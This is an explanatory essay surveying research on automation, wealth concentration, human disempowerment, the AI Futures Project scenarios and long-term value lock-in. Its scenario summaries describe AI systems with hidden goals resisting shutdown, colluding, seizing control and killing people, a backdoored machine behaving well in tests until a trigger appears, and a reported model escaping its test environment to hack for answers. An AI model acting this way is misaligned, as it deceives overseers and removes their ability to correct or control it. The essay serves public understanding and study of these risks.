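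The memo's timeline is harder to defend. In an interview for *AI's economic reckoning*, the economist Daron Acemoglu says that AI could definitely do 10% of jobs within ten years and that the disruption would be huge. But he considers it unrealistic to expect AI to do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years.

### Why machines have raised wages so far

Trammell and Patel look much further ahead and don't expect a crash. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so wealth tends to concentrate unless governments redistribute it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital (tools, machines and buildings) needed workers to be useful.

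Suppose the owners of 100 hammers rent them out for $10 each and earn $1,000. If they double the number of hammers, there aren't enough workers to use them all, and the rent might fall to $4, which would leave the owners with $800. Workers are now scarce relative to tools, so employers compete for them and wages rise. Economists call hammers and workers complements in this case. The more the owners invest, the more of the benefit goes to workers. This helps to explain why the owners of capital in developed countries have usually received between 20% and 40% of national income, and never nearly all of it.

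The result is different when robots need no operator. If owners double their robots and the rent falls only from $10 to $9, their income rises from $1,000 to $1,800. Further investment keeps raising it, and nothing shifts income back to workers. Trammell and Patel call the end of this process full automation, when capital is abundant and machines can make every product or a close substitute for it. Workers' share of income then approaches zero.

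Wages need not fall. They could rise, but more slowly than other income. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that economic theory alone can't settle whether pay would rise or fall. In the main simulation of *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, wages first rise with automation and then fall. Trammell and Patel's scenario therefore requires only that most income come from owning things, whereas Hanson's economy of copied workers depends on subsistence wages.

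### Three families over a century

Ownership is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel say that about 25% of Americans have zero or negative wealth. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%. About half of what the poorer half own is property, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses are of little use for robot manufacturing.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that this distribution of wealth would stay fixed, because nobody could get rich by working or founding a company and everyone's AI adviser would earn about the same return. Trammell and Patel instead expect the gaps to keep growing, because some people save more than others.

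In an invented example, three families each start with $1 million and earn 10% a year on it. They have no other income, and each saves a different share of what it earns.

| Share of income saved | Yearly growth of wealth | Spending in the first year | Wealth after 100 years | Yearly spending after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | $50,000 | $132 million | $6.6 million |
| 90% | 9% | $10,000 | $5.5 billion | $55 million |
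| 100% | 10% | $0 | $13.8 billion | $0 |

After a century, the family that saves 90% is about 42 times richer than the family that saves half. It also spends more than eight times as much, although it spent less for the first 43 years. The family that never spends anything is the richest. Under full automation the return on capital can stay at 10%, whereas with human workers so much saving would have lowered the return and raised wages.

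Differences in returns would widen the gaps further. Large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies, while most people have to wait until the companies sell shares to the public. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

Family fortunes have often ended when an heir spent them. Trammell and Patel think a family that lost its fortune this way in an automated economy could almost never recover, because nobody could become rich again by working. Parents who foresee this have a reason to set up trusts that stop their descendants from spending the money. AI might make these trusts easier to enforce.

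Poor countries would face the same problem as poor families. These countries have grown quickly by bringing modern equipment to large numbers of underused workers, and that would no longer work if equipment could run without workers. Oil and minerals wouldn't make up for the lost growth, since natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

### Must workers' share fall to zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that the owners' share could rise a long way but considers 100% a very special case. It would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital to keep growing faster than labour income for ever.

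Albrecht doubts the second because rapid progress makes machines lose value quickly. If a chip loses 30% of its value every year and savers want another 3% for waiting, the chip has to earn 33% a year to be worth buying. For capital to grow without limit, the next machine must always earn that much, however many exist already. A shortage of land or energy could prevent this. Growth in capital would then level off, perhaps with owners receiving 70% or 80% of all income.

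This weakens the claim that heirs will own everything, but much of the scenario still holds. If owners received 80% of income, families who saved more would still pull ahead of the rest. The main difference is that other people would have wages to live on, and some could save enough to become owners.

### Taxing the heirs

Trammell and Patel propose a high, progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. The tax would have to be worldwide because investors can put new money wherever taxes are low. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor then puts all new money into the other country, the amount there will be twice the amount in the high-tax country after about eight years at a 5% return, or less than a year at a 100% return.

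Albrecht objects that workers would pay for such a tax even if every country adopted it. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax, then without the tax they will fund any machine that earns at least 5%. With a 50% tax, a machine has to earn 10%, so nobody builds the ones that would have earned 6% or 8%. Workers then have less equipment, so their wages fall.

This objection is serious as long as most people live on wages, but it is much weaker in the world that Trammell and Patel describe. If wages were only 1% of all income, a tax that collected 10% of all income and gave it to workers would give them ten times their wages. They could lose half their wages and still be far better off, although slower growth would gradually reduce the gain.

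Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a flat tax on consumption would not discourage saving. But the family in the table that never spends anything would never pay the tax, and its share of the world's capital would keep growing. Trammell and Patel therefore want to redistribute capital itself, so that many people keep some control over production.

A current US bill by Senator Bernie Sanders would do something similar through the state. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* says the bill would take a 50% stake in AI and robotics firms with receipts above $200 million, and argues that putting the government in boardrooms would create bad incentives. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, states that the eight richest Americans own more than the poorest 59% of households combined. A public stake would give citizens a claim on the profits, but like citizens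 of oil states, they would depend on the government to pay out the money and use its power for their benefit.

### Whether property protects people

Trammell and Patel assume that human owners keep what their machines earn. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts this, citing Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, often without violence.

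The aristocrats' land stayed valuable, but factories and railways earned far more, and other people built them. In principle, the aristocrats could have bought a share of everything new. Beren thinks this is hard even today, because index funds mostly cover established companies, while much of the growth comes from new ones that outsiders can't easily invest in.

Aristocrats also knew how much a field could produce, so they could charge a farmer nearly all of the surplus as rent. They couldn't judge a factory this way, and industrialists kept most of the gains. Human investors may understand AI-run businesses just as poorly. If AIs kept some of the profits and reinvested them, the human share would shrink with each round. If it fell by 1% per round, it would halve in 69 rounds. Beren suspects that newcomers usually capture more than half of new value. If the human share halved each round,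 it would be less than 1% of the total after seven rounds.

One weakness of the comparison is that industrialists had the legal right to own factories, while AIs today can't own anything. If the law treats every AI as somebody's property, its profits belong to its owner. Beren accepts that this matters, and recommends preventing AIs from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently. Beren sees little direct profit in building AIs that can do these things, though some will probably appear eventually.

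Beren also argues that human owners could lose their influence even if AIs own nothing. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and rarely control it closely. If the managers are AIs that think faster than any investor and deal mainly with other AIs, the owners may receive dividends for decades without deciding anything.

Property also needs a state to enforce it. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if nobody needs workers, because the ability to destroy can give people power, as the ability to produce does. They mention biological weapons as a dangerous example, and hope for a safer way to give ordinary people enough leverage to demand a say. One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* replied under their essay that such weapons threaten people far more than they threaten a state run by machines. A government that feared its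 citizens would also have a reason to want fewer of them or to control them more tightly. The reply is convincing, and Trammell and Patel don't describe any safer source of leverage.

People without power might still live well. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers what would happen if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners. Once that wealth had doubled sixteen times, 1% of it would give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. If the economy doubled every three months, this would take four years. Beren also thinks people might enjoy great abundance while their share of the economy falls towards zero.

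A commenter on the forum version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that aristocrats never had a single shared interest. Humanity doesn't have one either. The poorer half of Americans, who own 1% of publicly traded shares, have very little to lose if ownership passes from rich people to machines. It matters more to them whether the new owners would be as willing to support them and as easy to tax.

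### Whose wishes the money would follow

In Trammell and Patel's scenario, wealth goes to people who start rich, take well-judged risks, save almost everything and bind their heirs to do the same. These people would decide what the machines build. Anyone who spent a fortune on art, parties or helping strangers would lose influence. Charitable foundations could become very powerful, but mainly those that spend slowly. A founder's instructions from the 2030s might still direct a large part of the economy centuries later, even if nobody alive agrees with them.

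Redistribution would also favor some people's values over others'. Trammell and Patel note that if governments permanently limited inequality, most wealth could eventually belong to the descendants of people who have the most children. A family of ten would receive far more in total than a family of three, and parents would no longer have to divide a limited inheritance or pay for each child's education. By choosing equal shares, voters would give more weight with each generation to the values of high-birth-rate groups such as the Hutterites.

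## The AI Futures Project scenarios: AI 2027 and its successors

Trammell and Patel ask which families will own the machines, and they assume that the machines obey their owners. Three linked scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, drop that assumption. In the first, the machines either kill nearly everyone or obey a small committee. The second ends with two machines taking three-quarters of outer space and people keeping the rest. The third sets out what the project thinks governments should do instead.

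### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to predict the next few years as accurately as possible. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is the blogger who described the ascended economy. In their story, an American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any person and has goals that conflict with the company's. Staff find evidence of this while a Chinese competitor is catching up. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

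In the "race" ending of AI 2027, an AI called Agent-4 designs a successor that shares its goals and wins the trust of politicians. The American and Chinese AIs then make a deal that people mistake for a peace treaty. Robots take over production in special economic zones, where ordinary regulations don't slow them down, and people live well on the proceeds. By 2030 the AIs no longer need people and kill nearly everyone. They later breed human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything the AIs do, so all that survives of human values is a desire for approval, with no people left whose approval would mean anything.

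In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems that obey the committee. People become rich, but a handful command machines that nobody else can resist. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project* called this ending "utopia (sort of)". By 2026 the project was describing it as an irreversible concentration of power. Humanity still steers civilisation in Bales's sense, but nearly everyone's freedom depends on what the committee wants.

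### Rival machines divide up space

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two of AI 2027's assumptions. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Kokotajlo admits in a comment on the scenario that Agent-4 gave up too easily in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

The two rivals merge, and their system, Elara-3, turns out to be aligned. The US government has OpenBrain switch off Agent-4 and moves most of the company's computing power to the merged firm. But Agent-4 has already formed an alliance with Deep-2, the leading Chinese system, which also has its own goals. Agent-4 offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. The US government competes by offering access to 15% of its AI computing power to countries that open their data centres to inspection. More than a dozen countries,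 including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and begin using Agent-4. As the threat of war grows, many of the countries that use Agent-4 let it direct drones and missiles, because each expects to fall behind otherwise.

In December 2027, Iran attacks an American company's data centre. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they propose a settlement to Elara-3. Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will keep Earth and look after the other 25% of space for the United States and its allies. The White House agrees. Other governments sign a treaty to limit AI without learning that it also divides up the universe. The AIs design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both agreements, and governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power until it is ready.

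From 2029, people everywhere receive a basic income, and robots become part of daily life. Over the following decades, Elara-3 helps to overthrow authoritarian governments, and countries join a world government led by the United States. Humans settle their quarter of space and permanently lose the rest. Human values survive there, but American priorities have the most influence, and most of humanity had no say in the bargain.

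The split favors ruthless machines. If Elara-3 cared only about territory and expected a 90% chance of winning a war, it should have refused any share below 90%. It accepts 25% because it also cares about the people a war would kill, and because people prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything. The other two machines have neither concern, so they can demand more than their strength would justify.

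The peaceful ending is weak evidence that such a bargain would hold. The scenario's main author thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo finds the sequence slightly too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often when people act out these crises in the project's exercises.

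### Plan A: an agreement to slow down

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the writers give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. He also mentions a roughly 15% chance that it would end in total catastrophe even if governments adopted it.

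Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that China has reason to sign the agreement because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Because neither country trusts the other, they jointly control the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones and send inspectors to each other's data centres. The project estimates that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to build a dangerously powerful AI.

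AI companies have to publish their research, so dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing it. The United States puts new data centres in Mongolia, and China puts some in Canada, so that each side can do this without bombing the other's territory.

The two governments gradually raise the level of AI they allow. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems that match the best human experts in nearly every profession, and set vast numbers of copies to work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks that if the plan failed, the most likely cause would be regulators approving a dangerous system they believed to be safe.

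### How the robot economy grows

In this "slowdown", the economy still grows about 85% a year by 2032–33. Kokotajlo's explanation is that machines able to do any human job are in effect an extra population that factories can double once or twice a year.

Suppose people supply 100 units of work and machines supply 1. The machines' contribution doubles every year, while people's stays the same. If output rises in line with total work, the economy grows by 1% in the first year, 39% in the seventh and 84% in the tenth. Growth looks ordinary for years and then rises very quickly, although only the number of machines has changed. The example leaves out shortages of land, energy and raw materials, which would slow growth unless machines found ways around them.

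Governments in Plan A eventually limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots and requiring companies to buy permits for them. One reason is military. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large after ten years. Governments also confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties can inspect, so that they can see what the robots build. In *AI 2027*, such zones instead let companies build robots without the usual rules.

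A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote saying that average wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year.

### Living on a citizens' dividend

In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. The permit fees pay for a citizens' dividend, much as Moravec's tax on robot companies paid for pensions. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, while a report on the trading platform Webull puts it at $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040.

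Most of the increase in Alexander's figures must come from something other than economic growth, such as a larger share of national income passing through the permits. An economy that doubles once a year grows fourfold in two years, while this dividend grows 64-fold. The figures show that the project expects enormous abundance, but they are also adjusted for an extreme fall in prices, so they are hard to compare with today's salaries and don't show how much anyone could buy.

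Adults outside the United States and China receive an average of $1,200 a year from the US government, according to Webull. That is less than 3% of the first payment to Americans given in the same report. Kokotajlo says the smaller payments to foreigners are partly a guess about politics, and that his team would do things somewhat differently if it were in charge.

The dividend also creates the same problem that states dependent on oil revenue have. Kokotajlo acknowledges that governments have less incentive to care about people who are "just mouths to feed". He hopes honest AI advisers will help voters notice when they are losing influence, and that permit income will spread financial power more widely.

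### Who holds power in Plan A

During the 2030s, power is spread across many companies and countries. Each country regulates its own industry and can see what the others are doing. Because companies publish how they train their systems, outsiders can check the systems for hidden loyalties to a chief executive or a president. Kokotajlo compares this disclosure to the list of ingredients on food.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that power would be more evenly spread than today, only that it would be less concentrated than under the other plans he has considered. His example of lie detectors shows how uncertain this is, because their effect depends on who already has the power to demand answers. In the scenario, engineers invent reliable ones in the mid-2030s, and voters press politicians to answer questions while connected to them. He says leaders could instead use them to find and remove potential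 whistleblowers.

Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that alignment works, governments hand what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" to AI. Presidents continue to make everyday policy, but machines control the nuclear weapons and can refuse to take part in a coup. People have given up final control over the use of force, but unlike the characters in Asimov's story, they know it and have agreed to it. If the researchers were wrong about alignment, people would have no realistic way to take that power back.

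### Human values in Plan A

Alexander expects that under Plan A, each country will give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". Minority views could survive this way, but the outcome would probably favour whoever had the most to offer.

The AI 2040 epilogue proposes giving everyone claims on distant space, which they can sell, and banning slavery and torture there. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that rich people would buy up galaxies, making today's differences in wealth permanent. It argues that after AGI, wealth will mainly buy longer life rather than luxuries, so someone with one galaxy might die about a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. Its main precedent is Russia after communism, where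 people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, which let a few buyers take control.

The comparison with Russia is weaker if everyone already has a large income, because many Russians were short of money, while people on Plan A's dividend would not have to sell anything to buy food. A reader in the Alignment Forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* also doubts that all the money on Earth could persuade more than a small minority to sell. But nobody knows how little people would accept for a galaxy they will never see. The critique suggests banning such sales, as many countries ban the sale of organs, or handing out space in stages so that later generations can correct mistakes.

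Other readers worry about what people would do with their claims. A believer could ask an AI to keep them faithful forever, and others might copy this to prove their loyalty. One reply is that even dogmatic settlers would change within a few centuries, and that letting people live differently has usually worked better than fighting over religion. That reply relies on how beliefs changed when no machine could preserve them.

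One of the scenario's writers responded that AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all of these problems, but conceded that making them that good may be very difficult and regretted not having thought about it more carefully. This is a serious gap because Plan A relies on the AIs' judgement for the questions about values that people find hardest.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

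When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, it considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave somewhat later median dates, by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. Readers often misread the title as meaning that the project expected AGI in 2027.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. An update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the speed, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, though Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would delay it. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full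 automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

Alexander credits the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. Kokotajlo thinks alignment has gone somewhat worse in reality than in the scenario. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to its test. Nothing that serious happens in the scenario's 2026. He is more hopeful about politics than before, because the Trump administration has been willing to confront Anthropic, while the government in the scenario falls under the influence of the leading AI company.

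The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but many other forecasters erred more in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. The general public and forecasters with excellent records on world politics underestimated AI most, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. These results make the scenario's account of technical progress more credible. They are much weaker evidence on whether machines would seize power or robots would double the economy every year, since those claims concern later stages.

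### AI as a normal technology

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. A laboratory may invent something in a month that a hospital needs years to test, approve and fit into its routines. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

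Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a machine's abilities from its power. A very capable system can do little harm if people limit its access, monitor it and can switch it off, which the two think is possible without first solving alignment. They expect human work to shift towards instructing and supervising AI, so that people lose many tasks but stay in charge.

Many economists also expect slow change. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, experts forecast only about 4%. Some economists pointed out that productivity gains from electricity, cars and personal computers came decades after those technologies spread, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of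 the survey.

Part of the gap between 4% and 85% arises because the two figures assume different AI capabilities. The survey's rapid scenario has AI surpass people at many tasks, while Plan A has machines that can do nearly all tasks and build more machines. The rest of the disagreement is about whether machines have to work through existing organisations. A robot factory in a special economic zone doesn't need to retrain anyone or redesign an old building. It still needs electricity, raw materials and a government willing to create the zone, and securing each could take years.

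Kokotajlo can also cite sales as evidence of fast adoption. OpenAI's revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and at that rate it would reach the level he associates with AGI by the early 2030s. But companies can buy AI long before they learn to use it well, so revenue doesn't show that the delay between buying a technology and benefiting from it has disappeared.

Competition weakens the argument that people will stay in charge. In the second scenario, governments can in principle refuse to give Agent-4 control of their weapons, but they fear their neighbours. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation and on companies' interest in avoiding accidents, which work best when a firm or country can wait without falling behind its rivals.

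In November 2025, members of both sides published an essay together in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until something like strong AGI exists, and that such AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that companies should be more open about their work, and that governments should watch for a secret, self-accelerating research programme. Plan A builds on several of these points.

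The joint essay also holds that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. Plan A follows this rule for its first decade, then gives AI control of the nuclear weapons if researchers have become very certain it is safe. Anyone who doubts that such certainty is possible has reason to support the plan's first decade but reject its ending.

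## AGI and lock-in: whether one set of values could last for millions of years

Plan A ends with machines in control of the nuclear weapons and people unable to regain control. With AGI, an arrangement like this could last longer than any government in history. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution could pursue almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

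The argument has three steps. First, people could store a very detailed account of their values without losing any of it. Second, AI systems could interpret and act on that account faithfully. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution to preserve and carry out those values, and gave it the means to defend itself, probably nothing on Earth would stop it. The AI would have to do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but would not have to be superintelligent.

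Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that AGI makes it technically feasible for one set of values to last for millions of years. They don't predict that this will happen, and they acknowledge that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals its founders couldn't change later. They also don't say it would be good. Such an institution could enforce a terrible ideology or protect basic human rights.

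"AGI and Lock-in" presents the first and third steps as solid but the second as less certain, because nobody can list every possible cause of drift. If no aliens interfere, the paper judges it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and says the arguments robustly support a probability of at least 20%. It expresses the most confidence about millions of years on Earth, since a society could manage that by giving up all growth and change.

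"AGI and Lock-in" considers a feature of the world locked in when many outcomes were possible before some moment and far fewer are likely afterwards. Laws can therefore be locked in even if rulers could change them, as long as they almost certainly never will.

### Why no regime has lasted

Rulers die, and their successors often have different goals. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer without ageing. Ending ageing alone would therefore do little to extend most dictators' rule, because they usually lose power for other reasons first.

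A society's dominant values often change through a coup or a revolution. Coups succeed when soldiers and police join in or stand aside, and machines loyal to the rulers would do neither. New inventions also change what people value. Farming brought people into larger groups and made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would fade once people and machines had invented nearly everything important. It could fade earlier if one coalition was so far ahead that no invention would let a weaker group overtake it.

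Rivals are harder to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Outsiders can also change a society without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, and Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. AGI would not end pressure from outsiders unless one power, or an alliance, came to dominate the world. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the absence of a world government so far is weak evidence about the future, because one has been technologically feasible only for a short time.

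Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* gave a similar list in 2021, with two more causes of change. One is that governments have never been able to see or control most of what happens in their countries, but someone who ran the computer behind a virtual world could monitor everybody in it. The other is that elected governments usually try to improve people's lives, which means changing things, though that motive might weaken once there was little left to improve.

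### Copying without mistakes

Storing the values is the easiest step. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of one bit, a 0 or a 1, and each copy has a probability of 0.001 of flipping before the next repair. At each repair, a computer resets all three copies to match the majority. This fails only if at least two copies flip in the same interval, which has a probability of 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about 3 in a million. The table shows what happens with more copies and a repair every day.

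| Copies | Chance that the vote fails at one repair | Chance of at least one failure in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Almost certain |
| 3 | 3 in 1 million | Almost certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 97% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 1.3% |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | 0.005% |

Each extra pair of copies makes failure roughly 300 times rarer. Repairing three copies ten times as often also cuts failures over the same period to about a tenth, if a copy's chance of flipping is proportional to the time between repairs.

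A stored mind would contain an enormous number of bits, but real computer memory is much more reliable than this. If each copy of a bit had a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping in a day, keeping five copies and repairing them daily would give a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) about a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without an error. Computers can protect calculations similarly by doing each part several times on different hardware and using the most common answer. For a calculation with *w* operations, the total work grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is huge.

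The arithmetic holds only if the copies fail independently. A meteor that hit the building would destroy them all at once, so the institution would have to keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Voting also can't correct a mistake that was in the original.

### Keeping the meaning

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could preserve its founders' values by storing minds as well as texts. People can still read the Bible, for example, but they can't ask those who wrote it about dilemmas that new technology has created. An institution's founders could spend years discussing difficult cases with an AI, or have their own brains emulated. When a hard question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored AI or emulation and ask it to judge. The copy's values could not have drifted, because it would have no memory of earlier cases.

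But the judge has to learn about new situations. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and a thousand years later somebody makes a million copies of himself just before an election. The stored judge knows exactly what the founders thought about voting, but the founders never considered copies. It must learn how copying works, whether the copies think alike and how people now live. Learning this may change its idea of what a person is, and it is unclear whether that change would be drift or a sensible response to new facts.

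Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could test a verdict by showing a summary of it to a less informed copy and asking whether it breaks a rule that the founders never wanted broken. The institution could also brief many copies in different ways to see whether the order of the arguments changes the verdict. If the copies disagree at random, a majority vote helps. But copies of one mind are not independent in the way that well-separated bits are. An argument that misleads one copy may mislead them all, and a majority vote would then not correct the mistake.

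An institution that feared this could refuse to hear the argument. It could train simple AI systems to recognise dangerous ideas, choose safe but second-rate options in hard cases, and forbid philosophy or even new technology. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this would work, but hope that few institutions would do it. The case for stability is therefore strongest for institutions that refuse to learn. If careful thought eventually leads everyone to similar values, these may also be the only institutions that could keep very different values.

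The institution would also need machines that act on the verdicts. It could test each machine in simulated crises, reset it often and have other machines supervise it. A disloyal machine might still behave well in every test and wait for a signal that the testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number. Supervisors might catch it by reading its internal computations. Developers can't read them reliably yet, though Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a determined institution eventually could.

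### Surviving disasters and enemies

"AGI and Lock-in" cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending human civilisation for good. At that rate, the chance of such a disaster within a million years is about 63%. Machines would be much harder to destroy. The worst asteroids and volcanoes kill mainly by filling the air with dust, which stops crops from growing but wouldn't affect a computer that runs on nuclear power. Complex life on Earth will probably die out in 1–2 billion years as the sun changes, so an institution preserving one set of values would eventually have to leave Earth.

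Human opponents could be easier to control than the weather if the institution assigned one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost around $10 an hour or less. At $10 an hour, watching eight billion people 24 hours a day would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the cost a decade later would be between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion a year, and an economy full of AGI would also be far richer.

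Finnveden and colleagues doubt that control would need to go so far. A dominant institution might only have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space it doesn't govern. It could still let them vote on its policies. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because one attack might do worldwide damage if power is very centralised.

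### Hanson's and Karnofsky's doubts

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objects that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, but their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age, yet it "rots". Immortality doesn't lead to world domination either. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria still compete fiercely.

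Cities are a weak comparison because no city can bring back its founders in their original state and let them overrule its current leaders. Software is a better one. An old program usually stops working because the machines and programs it depends on have changed, even though its own code is intact. The judge in the voting example has the same problem. An institution could prevent this by keeping its surroundings from changing, but only if no competitor kept improving.

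Hanson also doubts that one power will take over. He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on a very fast takeoff. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids part of this objection because its third step assumes that most of the world's powers have agreed. But someone who thinks they will never agree can accept all three steps and still expect no lock-in of this kind.

Karnofsky called his earlier treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and wrote that he was "far from confident" in his thinking about it. He thinks competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove. That competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained the equivalent of a lead of several centuries, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend.

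The distant future might be predictable even if competition continued, because hardworking and aggressive minds could fill most of the galaxy. Arnold feared this outcome when he wrote about *Accelerando*. Hanson complains that MacAskill confuses this process with conquest by a ruler whose values never change. The two call for opposite remedies, since a strong central power could prevent the competition but might become such a ruler. The remaining possibility Karnofsky describes is a world that stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately protect its diversity.

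One reason to expect lock-in eventually, according to Karnofsky, is that a society that rejects it can still choose it later, but may be unable to undo it once chosen. If the chance of entering permanent lock-in were 0.1% every year, the cumulative chance would reach 63% after a thousand years and 99% after five thousand. But if the yearly chance halved every century, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 18%. Finnveden and colleagues point out, however, that a society that made lock-in permanently unlikely would already have stabilised something about itself.

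Contact with aliens could also end lock-in, but probably much later. Hanson expects any power that dominates Earth's civilisation to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so he says "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens could end lock-in, and they also expect the meeting to be billions of years away. This is a good reason to doubt that lock-in would last forever, but a billion years is still about 200,000 times as long as people have had writing.

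### How early choices could last without a single ruler

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) argues that early choices could shape the distant future even if nobody rules the world. For example, two countries could sign a treaty and build all their police and military AIs to enforce it. Each country would need to inspect the other's AIs closely enough to know what they would do, which nobody can do today.

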